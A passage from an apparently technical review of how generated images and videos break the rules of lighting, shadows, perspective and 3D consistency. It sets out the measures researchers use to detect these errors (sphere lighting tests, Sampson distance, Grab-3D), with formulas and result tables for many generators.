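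Sarkar and colleagues expect growth alone to help less. They argue that a generator has to coordinate fine detail across long distances in the picture to get perspective or shadows right. Face generators are known for giving a person two differently shaped earlobes, which should be easier to match than the geometry of a counter and a floor. They suggest adding explicit geometric reasoning to the generator, or a training objective that rewards correct geometry, instead of relying on more training data.

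Both views could be right, since a later generator may have both a new design and more data. But if growth alone is enough, errors should shrink as models get newer and bigger.

### Grey spheres in real rooms

Giroux and colleagues checked this for the direction of light. They used a collection of about 1,000 indoor scenes, each photographed repeatedly while a motor pointed a flash in different directions. Every scene contains a matte grey sphere and a chrome one, which show the light that reached them. After removing unsuitable pictures, they had 23,023 photographs covering 24 lighting directions.

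They covered both spheres with flat grey discs so that a generator couldn't copy the real shading, then asked each of 16 generators to paint two matte grey spheres in place of the discs. A program found the sphere painted in place of the real matte one and adjusted the light and material of a computer-rendered sphere until it looked like the painted one. The generator's error is the angle between the light direction on the rendered sphere and the light direction on the real one.

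The table gives the median errors for eight of the models, in order of release.

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 8.1 | 34.84° |
| FLUX.1 Fill | November 2024 | 11.9 | 11.38° |
| HiDream | July 2025 | 17.1 | 24.77° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 17.4 | 28.17° |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 32.2 | 15.80° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 6.2 | 11.92° |
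| FLUX.2 klein 4B | January 2026 | 3.9 | 16.74° |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | 9.1 | 15.68° |

FLUX.1 Fill had the lowest error of all 16 models, and its successors did worse. FLUX.2 dev was no more accurate than FLUX.2 klein 9B, despite having more than three times as many parameters. Google's Nano Banana 1 and 2 were the most accurate closed models, but they were slightly less accurate than FLUX.1 Fill and Z-Image Turbo.

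Stable Diffusion 3.5 was a step backwards, so the table's improvement since then may not reflect longer-term progress. On a smaller sample, the model listed as the oldest of the 16 had a median error of about 17 degrees, close to that of the FLUX.2 models. Its listed date of December 2021 looks wrong, because the file the researchers used is a version of SDXL, which came out in 2023. The comparison may cover less than the four years they describe. The researchers conclude that developers don't train specifically for accurate lighting, so accuracy is a by-product that varies from model to model.

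The measuring program also makes errors, with a median of 2.55 degrees on computer-rendered spheres. On the real spheres, its estimates differed by a median of 9.35 degrees from the directions given by the highlights, and the researchers treat that figure as an upper limit on its error. The program's error may therefore account for much of FLUX.1 Fill's 11.38 degrees, and the half-degree gap between the two best models means very little. Further improvement would also be hard to detect with this method. But measurement error doesn't explain why so many later models did clearly worse than FLUX.1 Fill.

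A generator's settings can affect these errors more than the choice of model does. The guidance scale controls how strictly a generator follows its prompt. When the researchers raised it far above the recommended value, Z-Image Turbo's median error rose from 11.8 to 49.4 degrees.

Some models also failed to paint usable spheres. Hunyuan 2.1 succeeded in about one attempt in six, and FLUX.1 Fill in more than nine in ten. The median errors exclude these failures, and models that failed often tended to have larger errors on their usable spheres.

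### Which lighting is hardest

The errors depended heavily on where the light came from. With the three worst models excluded, the typical error was 11.51 degrees for light from the front and 11.90 degrees for light from above. It was about 20 to 23 degrees for light from either side and 41.94 degrees for light from above and behind the spheres.

The models tended to move the light towards the camera. When a typical model painted a sphere as if the light were 25 degrees to one side, the real light was about 45 degrees to that side. This is probably because photographers usually keep the light behind them, a habit that also showed in Farid's garden spheres. An analyst should therefore be most likely to find a lighting error in a picture where the light is behind the subject, although less of the shading is visible in such a picture.

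The models matched the colour of the light better than its direction. In every model, the median colour difference between the painted and real spheres was below the level that the researchers call significant. Hunyuan 2.1 was among the best at colour despite its 28-degree error in direction. A generator can match colour by copying the tint of nearby surfaces, but it can't get the direction of the light that way.

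The two spheres in each scene also allowed a test of consistency within a picture. Because they stand in different places, the light reaches them from slightly different directions. The researchers measured the angle between the two directions for the real spheres and for the painted ones, then subtracted the real angle from the painted one. The median difference was 5 degrees or less for 12 of the 16 models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 exaggerated the variation by 13.3 degrees, while Stable Diffusion 2 mostly did not vary the light at all.

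Giroux and colleagues take this as evidence that most models represent the lighting of the whole room to some extent and don't just blend each sphere into its surroundings. That seems reasonable, but the measure is lenient. Two spheres can get a perfect score even if both are lit from 30 degrees too far to the left. Positive and negative differences also cancel out in a median, so a model can score well overall while getting many individual pictures wrong.

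The study gives another example of medians hiding errors. The researchers calculated the nine lighting coefficients for each sphere, as Farid had done, and every model's medians were fairly close to those of the real spheres. Yet the same models were typically wrong by 11 to 35 degrees on individual spheres. Farid also compared medians, so the match he found between generated and photographed spheres has the same weakness.

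All of these scenes were indoors, with one main light and no light directly behind the spheres. The results don't cover sunlight, rooms with several lamps, or objects with more complicated shapes. Most of the errors were also smaller than 30 to 40 degrees, the size at which people started to notice them in earlier experiments.

### From inserted spheres to whole pictures

Like a filled-in mirror, an inserted sphere has to match a room that already exists. A generator that draws a whole picture can use frontal light, which it handles best. An analyst has no correct light direction to compare such a picture with, and can check only whether the objects are lit consistently. If the generator shades everything as though the light were 20 degrees further to the left, the picture is consistent and there is no error to find.

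Whole pictures are harder in another way, because a generated street may contain dozens of objects whose lighting has to match. If two objects have independent errors of 15 degrees each, their lighting will typically differ by about 21 degrees. An analyst using Riess and colleagues' outline method often couldn't tell that difference from a measuring error. For these reasons, the error on inserted spheres can't be converted into the share of whole pictures with inconsistent lighting.

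Farid's counts for whole pictures date from 2022. Sarkar and colleagues studied generators from about 2023, but their classifiers don't count errors. Okumura and colleagues picked street scenes that had faults. Farid's 2025 demonstration used a single image, a hostage picture.

In 2026, Rückerl measured painted floors, and Basson and colleagues measured filled-in mirrors. Like the spheres, these were edits to existing pictures. All this evidence shows that generators newer than DALL·E 2 can still break the rules of perspective, shadows and reflections. It doesn't show how often current ones do so when they generate a whole picture.

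Repeating Farid's prompts with a current generator would be an easy way to test whether it still makes these errors. DALL·E 2 failed on all 25 kitchens, so its true failure rate on that prompt was almost certainly above 85%. If a current generator failed on only 15 of 25, that would be good evidence of improvement, provided the analyst drew the lines the same way and also tested photographs of real kitchens.

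### Knowing which way a shadow falls

Image generators do at least seem to have learned roughly where a shadow should go. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, tested this with ShadowBench, a set of 458 scenes made from real photographs. Each scene was photographed with and without an object, so the researchers could separate the object and its shadow from the background. They then made three versions of each scene: one with the correct shadow, one with no shadow, and one with the object and its shadow mirrored but the background unchanged, so that the shadow usually conflicts with the light in the rest of the scene.

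The researchers first tested 21 vision-language models, the kind that ClueAegis uses to check pictures for faults. The better models could describe visible shadows. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified whether a shadow fell to the left or right 92.4% of the time, compared with 97.6% for people.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the lighting. With the shadow removed, they had to choose whether it would fall left, right or towards the camera. The 19 open models averaged 35.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Gemini reached 50.8% and people 85.7%.

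In the test closest to forensic work, the models were given the correct and mirrored versions side by side and had to pick the correct one. The open models averaged 51.4%, barely above chance, and GPT-5 scored 54.1%. Gemini was the only model clearly above chance, at 63.0%, while people scored 90.9%. Most of the open models nearly always chose the same side, regardless of which picture was there. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help.

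The mirrored shadows typically pointed about 150 degrees away from the correct direction, a far larger error than most of those an analyst would need a ruler to find. Asking one of these models whether the shadows in a picture look right is therefore close to useless, although the scores are from June 2026 and don't cover later models.

Morita and colleagues also rotated the shadow without mirroring the object, and the open models' average rose to 64.0%. But the object could not cast a shadow of that shape, and the editing can leave other traces. When the researchers rebuilt the shadows to remove these clues, the average fell to 52.3%. Like Esfahani and colleagues' model, these models had done better by detecting signs of how the researchers made the fault.

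Image generators did far better on the same scenes. The researchers gave FLUX.1-Kontext, an open image editor, the pictures without shadows and asked it to add one, without telling it which way the shadow should fall. People who didn't know the right answer then judged which way the new shadow fell. Its direction was correct in 85.9% of scenes, about as often as when people worked out the direction themselves. With a vision-language model as the judge, four editors, including products from OpenAI and Google, scored between 61% and 80%.

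The researchers attribute the gap to training, because a model has to learn where shadows fall to reproduce pictures but not to describe them in words. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it by training a model both ways.

The result fits well with the sphere study, because "correct" here only means choosing the right one of three directions. Each direction covers at least 90 degrees, so a shadow that is 20 or 30 degrees off will often count as correct. Farid's test on the cubes is much stricter because all the lines have to meet at one point, so a generator can easily fail it after passing the first test.

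The researchers also used the editor to help the vision-language models. The editor drew its own version of the shadow, and the model chose whichever of the two candidate pictures matched it better. The open models' average rose from 51.4% to 73.5%, and the best reached 89.6%, close to the human score. A detector could work the same way, but it would probably miss errors much smaller than these. It might also fail on pictures from a generator similar to the editor, because the editor could make the same mistake when drawing the shadow for comparison.

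### Building the rules into a generator

Sarkar and colleagues suggested a training objective that rewards correct geometry. Upadhyay and colleagues had already built one for perspective in 2023 and used it to retrain Stable Diffusion 2 on about 50,000 photographs of London with known vanishing points.

Ordinary training penalises only errors in the predicted noise. Upadhyay and colleagues added a second step. They subtract the predicted noise to get an estimate of the clean latent, and the decoder turns it into a picture. From each known vanishing point v, the program then draws lines across the picture at many angles. For each line i it calculates

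Dᵢ(v) = Σ |dᵢ · G|

where the sum runs over the pixels on the line, G is the change in brightness at a pixel, and dᵢ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the line. The product is large where an edge runs along the line, so Dᵢ measures how much edge points straight at v.

Suppose a window ledge is 200 pixels long and adds 1 per pixel. If it points at the vanishing point, it adds 200 to a single line. If it is 5 degrees off, it crosses a band about 17 pixels wide, and with one line per pixel it adds only about 11 to each. The program compares these totals for the generated picture with those for the real photograph:

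error = (error in the predicted noise) + 0.01 × (average over v of ‖D_generated(v) − D_photo(v)‖)

A slightly crooked ledge, which hardly affects the noise error, now has a cost of its own.

Fifty people judged the retrained model's pictures more realistic than the original model's 69.6% of the time. They also judged them more realistic than pictures from a model trained on the same photographs without the new term 67.5% of the time, so the improvement didn't come only from training on more photographs of buildings. The new term also made filled-in regions of photographs about 4% closer to the originals on a measure of perceived similarity.

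The new pictures were only slightly more useful as training data for other tasks than pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 2. Training a depth-estimation program on them lowered its error on street scenes by 7%, compared with 5% for the original model's pictures.

None of these figures measures how far the lines still miss a shared vanishing point, which an analyst would want to know. The researchers do show example pictures in which the lines converge better. The generator also received a depth map of each scene with the prompt, which gave it geometric information that an ordinary user's prompt doesn't contain.

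Work on shadows has gone further in calculating the physics directly. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Physical Reasoning into Diffusion-Based Shadow Generation Under the Sun and Sky*, add shadows to objects pasted into outdoor photographs. One program estimates the 3D position of every pixel and another estimates the direction of the sun. For a point O on the object and a point R elsewhere in the scene, they calculate

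a = s · (R − O) / |R − O|

where s is a vector of length 1 pointing away from the sun. If a is 1, the sunlight that would reach R passes through O, so R is in shadow.

In the earlier example, the top of the post is at (0, −0.5, 10) and the sun is in the direction (1, 1, 2). For the tip of the shadow, at (−1, −1.5, 8), a is exactly 1. For a point on the ground one metre to the right of the tip, a is 0.91, so the direction from that point to the top of the post is 24 degrees away from the direction of the sun.

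This gives a rough outline of the shadow, because the estimates of depth and sunlight are imperfect. A network refines the outline, and a diffusion model generates the final shadow. Another network estimates how reliable the outline and the light direction are, so the diffusion model can rely less on either one when it is unreliable.

On a standard test set, brightness and colour errors in the shadow region were 23% lower than with the previous best method, and errors in the shadow's outline were 30% lower. Brightness and colour errors fell most, by 31%, in pictures with no other shadow to copy, where a calculation should help most. The researchers generated five shadows for each picture and kept the one most like the real shadow, which a user couldn't do without having the real shadow. But the advantage was about the same when they averaged all five.

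*VSDiffusion* (Li and Zhang, 2026) uses the physics less directly. It estimates depth and the nine lighting coefficients from the picture and gives both to the diffusion model as guidance, without tracing rays from the object. Li and Zhang report better results than earlier methods on most measures.

Both systems add one object's shadow to a real photograph, so they could help a forger fix a composite. Neither generates a whole scene, and their shadows can be close to the real ones on average without the shadow lines meeting at the sun.

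Farid pointed out in 2022 that people rarely notice small perspective errors, so developers could also make a generator include slight ones on purpose to make its pictures easier to identify. This would work only for generators whose developers agreed to it.

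## Three-dimensional consistency across video frames

Each frame of a video must follow the same rules as a photograph, and the positions of everything in the scene must also be consistent across frames. If the camera moves, a generator that has drawn a convincing room must draw the same room from the new viewpoint.

### Vanishing points in a moving shot

A vanishing point depends on the direction of the lines relative to the camera, so it moves when the camera turns. In matrix form, the vanishing point v of lines with scene direction d is

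v ~ K R d

R is the rotation that converts scene directions into directions relative to the camera. K holds the camera intrinsics (the focal length and image centre), and ~ means that the two sides are equal once each is scaled to make its third coordinate 1. The camera's position doesn't appear in the formula, so moving the camera without turning it leaves the point in place.

Suppose the camera above the tiled floor slides a metre to the right, so that it is directly above the right-hand tile line. That line now runs straight up the middle of the frame. Ten metres ahead, the left-hand line moves from 100 to 200 pixels left of the centre. Both lines still approach the image centre.

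If the camera instead turns 1 degree to the right, that vanishing point moves left by 1,000 × tan 1°, or about 17 pixels. A vanishing point 1,000 pixels to the right of the centre moves about 34 pixels, because equal angles take up more of the image towards its edges.

An analyst rarely knows how the camera turned, but every vanishing point in the frame has to fit a single rotation. For example, a camera might face halfway between two perpendicular sets of tile edges, with their vanishing points 1,000 pixels either side of the centre. After the camera turns 10 degrees to the right, the points should be 1,428 pixels to the left of the centre and 700 to the right. The focal-length formula gives 1,000 pixels before and after the turn. If the right-hand point is at 800 pixels instead, the formula gives 1,069, as though the lens had zoomed in by 7%, but a real zoom would also have enlarged everything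 else in the frame by the same amount.

Grab-3D, a recent detector of generated video, relies on vanishing points. An analyst who uses them needs to know how the camera processed the footage, because many phones stabilize video by shifting and warping each frame, and this alone can move a vanishing point.

### Matching points between two frames

Analysts can also test corners and patches of texture, even in scenes without parallel lines. Suppose the same camera moves half a metre to the right without turning. A point that appeared at (200, 100) in the first frame appears at (200 − 500/Z, 100) in the second, where Z is its distance ahead in metres. That is (100, 100) for a point 5 metres away and (150, 100) for one 10 metres away. The analyst doesn't know the distance, but the point must be on the horizontal line at height 100, which is its epipolar line.

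Other camera movements give sloping lines, and the same reasoning applies. If X₁ and X₂ are the point's 3D positions relative to the camera in the two frames, then X₂ = RX₁ + t, where R is now the rotation between the frames and t the shift. X₂, RX₁ and t therefore lie in one plane, so X₂ · (t × RX₁) = 0. Replacing each 3D position with the direction of its pixel gives the epipolar constraint

x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

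Here x₁ and x₂ are the pixel positions with a 1 added as a third coordinate. The 3 × 3 fundamental matrix, F, combines the rotation, the shift and the camera intrinsics. In the example, the left-hand side is y₁ − y₂, the difference in height.

Real matches never satisfy the constraint exactly, so researchers measure the miss with the Sampson distance:

distance = |x₂ᵀFx₁| / √(a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²), with a = Fx₁ and b = Fᵀx₂

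This is approximately the smallest correction to the two points that would make them fit. If the second point is at (150, 104), the top of the fraction is 4 and the bottom is √2, so the distance is 2.8 pixels, which corresponds to moving each point 2 pixels towards the other's height. Some researchers, including Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025) in *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*, report the square of this distance, which would be 8 here.

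The program has to estimate F from the matches themselves. It typically calculates F from a small random set of matches, repeats this many times with a new set each time, and keeps the version that fits the most matches. A few bad matches therefore have little effect on the result.

The derivation assumes that the point stayed still between the frames. If a person walks across the room, matched points on their body can miss their epipolar lines even in genuine footage, and the Sampson distance then includes the person's movement as well as any error. Xue, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion or Integrity?*, therefore mask out moving objects before testing the background.

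Xue and colleagues also check whether the camera moved or only turned. If it only turned, a background point's position in the second frame doesn't depend on its distance, so the matrix KRK⁻¹ predicts one correct position for each point. This test is stricter than the epipolar one, which accepts a point anywhere along a line. They allow an average error of 2 pixels and report the share of matches that pass and their median error. They warn that shiny surfaces, very fast movement, unusual lenses and rolling shutters, which record a frame row by row, can disturb the results.

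The epipolar test misses errors that shift a point along its epipolar line. If the point 10 metres away appears at (170, 100) instead of (150, 100), it still passes, because a point 16.7 metres away would appear there. A third frame can expose the error. After the camera moves another half-metre, a point 16.7 metres away should appear at (140, 100) and one 10 metres away at (100, 100), so the error stays hidden only if the generator repeats it by placing the point at (140, 100).

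### Thrown objects

Some moving objects follow laws of their own. In 2012 Conotter, O'Brien and Farid published an early forensic test of geometry over time, for objects in free flight. A thrown ball follows the path

X(t) = X₀ + Vt + ½gt²

where X₀ is its starting position, V its starting velocity and g the acceleration due to gravity. Projecting this path through the camera gives the ball's expected position in every frame. If no starting position and velocity reproduce what the video shows, the throw didn't happen that way. The test assumes that only gravity affects the ball noticeably and that the background reveals any camera movement.

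For example, a still camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels films a falling football 10 metres away at 25 frames per second. The ball's downward movement increases by about 1.6 pixels with each frame. At 5 metres, it would increase by about 3.1 pixels. A football is about 22 centimetres wide, so it should look 22 pixels wide at 10 metres and 44 at 5. If the ball looks 22 pixels wide but its downward movement increases by 3.1 pixels with each frame, its size and acceleration are inconsistent, unless someone has sped up the footage by about 40%.

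### The first Sora clips

OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024 with a set of sample clips. Later that month, Li, Zhou and colleagues tried to reconstruct 3D scenes from clips on OpenAI's website (*Sora Generates Videos with Stunning Geometrical Consistency*, 2024). For comparison, they gave two rival generators, Pika and Runway's Gen-2, the first frame and prompt from each Sora clip.

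Their program matched points between video frames 30 apart and discarded matches more than 3 pixels from their epipolar lines. Across the six scenes in their results, it kept 62% to 78% of the matches in Sora's clips, 10% to 40% in Gen-2's and 5% to 30% in Pika's. In a clip of the Amalfi coast, it kept about 3,860 of 5,440 matches for Sora and 100 of 1,600 for Pika. The share kept for Sora also fell much more slowly as the frames got farther apart. The 3D models built from Sora's clips were more complete and detailed, partly because the clips were longer and showed more of each scene.

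The comparison favours Sora because OpenAI picked the clips to advertise its model. Li and colleagues also didn't test real footage, so their figures don't measure how close Sora came to it. A real clip would lose some matches too, since the matching program makes mistakes.

### Scores for newer generators

Sparse matches leave most of the frame untested, so newer measures check every pixel. Gu, Hur and colleagues (2025), in *GeCo*, use neural networks to estimate the depth at each pixel and the camera's movement. From these, they calculate how far each pixel of a static scene should have moved, and subtract that from the optical flow, an estimate of how far it did move. A second check compares the depths from different frames. The error at a pixel is

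error = √(m² + s²)

where m is the unexplained movement in pixels divided by the focal length, and s is the disagreement in depth as a share of the depth. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 5 pixels of unexplained movement add only 0.005 to m, while a 5% disagreement in depth adds 0.05 to s. The combined score therefore mostly reflects depth.

Gu and colleagues tested the measure on real clips with known faults. When they warped an object in one frame of an indoor clip, the combined score identified the frame 92% of the time. MEt3R, an older measure that compares visual features, did so 15% of the time. The depth check matters most when an object changes while something hides it, because optical flow can't track a hidden pixel.

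They then generated 2,560 clips of supposedly static scenes. The table shows the average errors for indoor scenes, along with the total movement in the clip as a percentage of the frame's diagonal.

| Model | Error | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.226 | 71% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.196 | 136% |
| WAN 2.2 | 0.244 | 107% |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.143 | 122% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.153 | 57% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.115 | 47% |
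| CogVideoX1.5 | 0.116 | 14% |
| LTX-Video | 0.038 | 21% |

LTX-Video has by far the lowest error, but its camera hardly moves, and a clip that repeated a single frame would have no error. Google's Veo 3.1 has a lower error than Sora 2 even though its camera moves nearly twice as much, and it also has the lower combined error in the other three types of scene.

When the prompt described a motionless globe, the models usually made it spin. Gu and colleagues suspect this is because most globes in the training videos were spinning. The measure correctly counts the spin as an error because they had asked for a static scene. But an analyst who doesn't know the prompt would have no reason to find the spin suspicious, since real globes spin too.

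Rankings of generators don't show how far any of them is from real video. Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored 300 real clips alongside 996 generated ones in *Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation*. Their program removes moving objects, divides the background into regions by distance, and estimates the camera's movement separately from each region. In a real scene, the estimates from a nearby wall and a distant hill should match. The score combines disagreement between regions with other checks, and lower is better.

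Real clips averaged 0.053 for general web video, 0.061 for driving footage and 0.064 for robots at work. The ten generators, mostly from 2023 and 2024, averaged between 0.072 and 0.323. Real footage still scored better when the researchers used a different program to estimate the camera's movement. Deliberately warping the driving footage raised its score to 0.098, and six of the ten generators scored worse than that.

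An analyst can't derive a threshold from these averages. Most individual real clips scored below 0.5, but so did the worst generator on average. Real driving clips also tended to score worse the more the camera moved (a correlation of 0.52). The best generator, Nvidia's Cosmos, had an advantage because it alone started from existing video.

### Leaving a room and coming back

The most recent of these tests, in *Orbia* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gave 27 current models a starting image and had each move the camera along a set path and back to the start. Eight were ordinary video generators that take an image and text. The others were world models, which let a user steer the camera through a generated scene. The clips last about 22 seconds in one set and a minute in the other.

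Lu and colleagues test whether the model preserves the scene in the starting image, whether it preserves what it invented outside that image when the camera returns, and whether the frames fit a single 3D scene. For part of the third test, they build a 3D model from 64 frames and use it to predict 16 others. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Follows the camera path | Preserves the starting scene | Preserves invented content | Fits one 3D scene |
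|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 43.2 | 72.8 | 67.7 | 72.5 |
| Kling 3.0 | 38.6 | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 27.9 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 74.6 |
| Genie 3 (world model) | 55.3 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 61.3 |
| SolarWM-H3 (world model) | 79.9 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| Gen3C (world model) | 75.5 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 60.2 |
| HY-WorldPlay (world model) | 45.3 | 66.8 | 69.8 | 70.3 |

The ordinary generators' videos fit a single 3D scene better on average than the world models' videos did (69.9 against 59.7), but they followed the requested camera path much less closely (32.5 against 57.3). These results may be connected, because a scene is easier to keep consistent when the model doesn't carry out a difficult camera movement.

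Gen3C guides new frames with a stored 3D record of the scene, which probably helps explain why it preserved the starting image best. Such a record isn't essential for 3D consistency, since SolarWM-H3 and HY-WorldPlay have none and their frames fit a single 3D scene better than Gen3C's did. Voyager, which does use scene geometry, had the lowest score on that test, at 46.3.

### Turning the measures into training signals

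Developers can also train a generator on any measure that a program can calculate. Kupyn and colleagues used the Sampson distance, which measures how well matched points fit their epipolar lines. They generated three clips from each prompt with Wan 2.1, a small open model, and scored each clip by this distance. They then used preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce clips like the better one of a pair and less likely to produce clips like the worse one.

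The average error fell from 0.190 to 0.131, and the share of clips that people judged geometrically consistent rose from 54% to 72%. The model could also have reduced its error by keeping the camera still, so the researchers added a penalty for lack of change between frames. A standard measure of movement still fell from 0.751 to 0.710, compared with 0.627 without the penalty.

Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VideoGPA*, argue that comparing pairs of frames can reward bad clips, because a frozen or smeared region may still satisfy the epipolar constraint. Their program instead builds a coloured 3D model from ten frames, renders it from each camera position, and compares the renders with the original frames. With about 2,500 preference pairs, they reduced the epipolar error of CogVideoX-5B from 0.584 to 0.548 for the text-to-video version and from 0.585 to 0.539 for the version that starts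 from an image. In a blind comparison of four versions of the image-based model, viewers chose theirs 53.5% of the time. However, the 3D models then reproduced the individual pixels of the frames slightly less accurately than before.

Neither method handles moving objects directly. Ackermann, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFlow*, designed a reward that does. Like Gu and colleagues, they compare the optical flow with the movement that the camera alone would cause. Each pixel's score is

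score = (1 − motion error) × (1 − depth error)

The motion error is the difference between a pixel's observed movement and the movement expected from the camera's motion, divided by their combined length plus 1 pixel. If a pixel moved 20 pixels and the expected movement was 16 in the same direction, the motion error is 4/37, or 0.11. With a depth error of 5%, the score is 0.85. A second part of the reward checks that whatever moved still looks the same when tracked by optical flow, so a walking person lowers the first part of the reward but not the second.

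The researchers trained the same small Wan 2.1 model with reinforcement learning. The model generated four clips per prompt and learned to favour those with above-average rewards. Training took about 24 hours on 16 processors. The table gives the Sampson distance before and after training.

| Scenes | Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Simple | 2.153 | 1.096 |
| Static | Complex | 3.377 | 1.488 |
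| Moving | Simple | 7.351 | 3.980 |
| Moving | Complex | 10.577 | 5.654 |

The errors roughly halved in every case. The figures for moving scenes are harder to interpret because the Sampson distance also counts real movement as error. Ackermann and colleagues compared frames only four apart to limit this, and they report that objects moved about as much as before.

Someone without access to a generator can repair its output instead. *Learning to Correct Geometry in Generated Videos* (2026) describes a separate model that corrects distorted clips. Its training data pairs real videos with distorted versions of the same shots, made by keeping a few frames from each video and having a generator fill in the rest.

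The corrector's results are mixed. In one test, it reduced the error from 184 to 169 when the camera made a full turn and returned to its starting view. On clips from three CogVideoX generators, it improved the fit to a reconstructed 3D scene for the two text-to-video models but made it slightly worse for the image-to-video model.

Researchers developing these methods disagree about why generators make the errors. Du and colleagues attribute them to the training objective, which rewards matching pixels rather than keeping a scene rigid. *Learning to Correct Geometry in Generated Videos* attributes them to the data. In most web video the objects move but the camera hardly does, so a model has few examples of how a static room's appearance changes with the viewpoint.

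Training on more footage of that kind isn't enough on its own. When Kupyn and colleagues continued training Wan 2.1 on real videos of static scenes, an automatic judge preferred the result to the original only 35% to 47% of the time. They think the model copied the narrow range of scenes and camera movements in that footage. The corrector learned from similar footage, but in pairs that showed which distortions to remove. None of the methods removed the errors completely. Still, all these improvements came without a new type of generator, which counts against Sarkar and colleagues' speculation that better geometry will need one.

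### Consequences for forensics

Consistency between frames is a weaker cue than it seems because software can measure it automatically. A developer can calculate the Sampson distance for thousands of clips and use the results to train a video generator, and a forger can use software to correct inconsistencies in a finished clip.

Training on one kind of geometry doesn't necessarily improve the others. Kupyn and colleagues also scored single frames with a perspective model from Sarkar and colleagues, and the average score barely changed, from 0.426 to 0.428. This makes sense because the epipolar constraint only requires the scene to be rigid. A kitchen with a crooked counter satisfies it if the counter stays equally crooked from every viewpoint. An analyst should therefore test vanishing points within a frame as well as matches between frames. None of these rewards measures whether a moving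 shadow stays in line with its light.

An analyst can't use a threshold from these studies. Kupyn and colleagues report an error of 0.190 for the untrained Wan 2.1 model, while Ackermann and colleagues report 2.153 or more, because the two groups used different prompts and procedures. To judge a disputed clip, the analyst would need to compare it with real footage that has similar camera movement and compression, using the same program to measure both. Kupyn and colleagues warn that repeated textures, blur and a lack of distinctive detail can make a consistent clip score badly or an inconsistent one score well.

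Many clips can't be tested for three-dimensional consistency. A clip of a person talking in front of a fixed camera shows the background from only one viewpoint, so the background can be perfectly consistent even in a fake.

### Clips that start from a real photograph

Most current video generators can animate an image that the user supplies. If that image is a real photograph, the first frame has correct perspective, shadows and reflections because a camera recorded them. Later frames can keep much of this. When the camera turns without changing position, a single matrix maps the old frame to the correct new one. Straight lines stay straight under this mapping, and lines that met at a point still do. The generator has to invent only what comes into view at the edges.

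Geometry is harder to keep consistent when the camera moves sideways, because near objects must shift more than distant ones and uncover new background. In these shots, there is only weak evidence that a video inherits consistent geometry from a real first frame. CogVideoX had almost the same epipolar error with a real first frame (0.585) as with text alone (0.584), though the two versions are separate models with different prompts. The image-based version of another generator, OpenSora, scored about twice as badly as the text-based one in Dou and colleagues' results. Pika and Gen-2 lost most of their matches even though they started from the same frames as Sora.

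In *Orbia*, Lu and colleagues found that models differed more in how well they preserved content they had invented than in how well they preserved the starting image. If a clip was generated from a starting image, an analyst who tests only its opening may be testing a genuine photograph. It is better to compare later frames, particularly parts of the scene that the first frame couldn't have shown, such as the wall behind a pillar or the far side of a room after the camera has turned.

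## Detecting generated video from its geometry

An analyst with a disputed clip has no reliable threshold for the Sampson distance or similar scores. A classifier avoids this problem by learning from many real and generated clips which measurements are typical of each. Sarkar and colleagues trained such classifiers on single images, but it remained unclear how much the classifiers relied on impossible geometry and how much on typical camera use. The same uncertainty applies to video detectors, and frame rate complicates it further.

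### How Grab-3D uses vanishing points

Most rooms have edges in three perpendicular directions, and Chen, Karaoglu and Gevers (2025), in *Grab-3D*, built a detector that follows their vanishing points through a clip. In each frame, a program finds the straight edges, groups those that point to the same place and estimates the three vanishing points. It then uses the camera intrinsics, K, to turn each point into a direction in space:

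d = K⁻¹x / |K⁻¹x|

where x is the pixel position, with a 1 added as before. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vanishing point 500 pixels to the right of the image centre gives a direction 26.6 degrees to the right.

The program describes each frame with 21 numbers. Nine give the three directions and six give the pixel positions of the vanishing points. The other six record how far each point lies outside the frame and whether the program found it.

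A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives these 21 numbers for every frame. It normally also needs a code for each frame's place in the sequence. Chen and colleagues replace that code with the difference between the frame's numbers and the previous frame's, so the network learns the order from how the geometry changes.

A transformer updates its description of each frame by taking a weighted average over all the frames, a step called attention. Grab-3D adds a geometric term to the usual weights:

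weights = A + λ · softmax(S/τ)

A holds the ordinary learned weights, and S holds the geometric similarity of each pair of frames. The softmax function turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, so frames with similar geometry influence each other more. The network learns λ and τ during training.

The last part checks for instability. A small network, trained only on real clips, converts the transformer's output back into three directions per frame. The program smooths these over time and calculates four residuals, for angle, velocity, acceleration and orthogonality. If a direction turns by 1 degree in each of three steps, its acceleration is zero. If it turns by 1, 1.6 and 0.4 degrees, the total is the same, but the acceleration is 0.6 and then −1.2. The orthogonality residual grows when the three directions stop being at right angles, as they would if a generator bent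 a wall while the camera passed it. The final layers combine the residuals with the transformer's output to produce a score.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar generators

Moving objects disturb the vanishing points, so Chen and colleagues used only clips in which nothing but the camera moves. They took 2,284 real clips from ARKitScenes and NYU Depth V2, two collections of indoor footage for research on 3D reconstruction. A language model described each real clip, and the researchers gave the description to video generators with an instruction to move only the camera. Generators that accept a starting image also received the clip's first frame.

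The generated clips in the training set came only from Wan 2.2 and CogVideoX. The table gives the AUCs on new clips from these two generators and from four others.

| Detector | Familiar generators | Stable Video Diffusion | Sora 2 | Veo 3 | Gen-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab-3D | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.925 | 0.939 | 0.979 |
| TALL | 0.911 | 0.854 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.896 |
| DeMamba | 0.935 | 0.845 | 0.686 | 0.856 | 0.849 |
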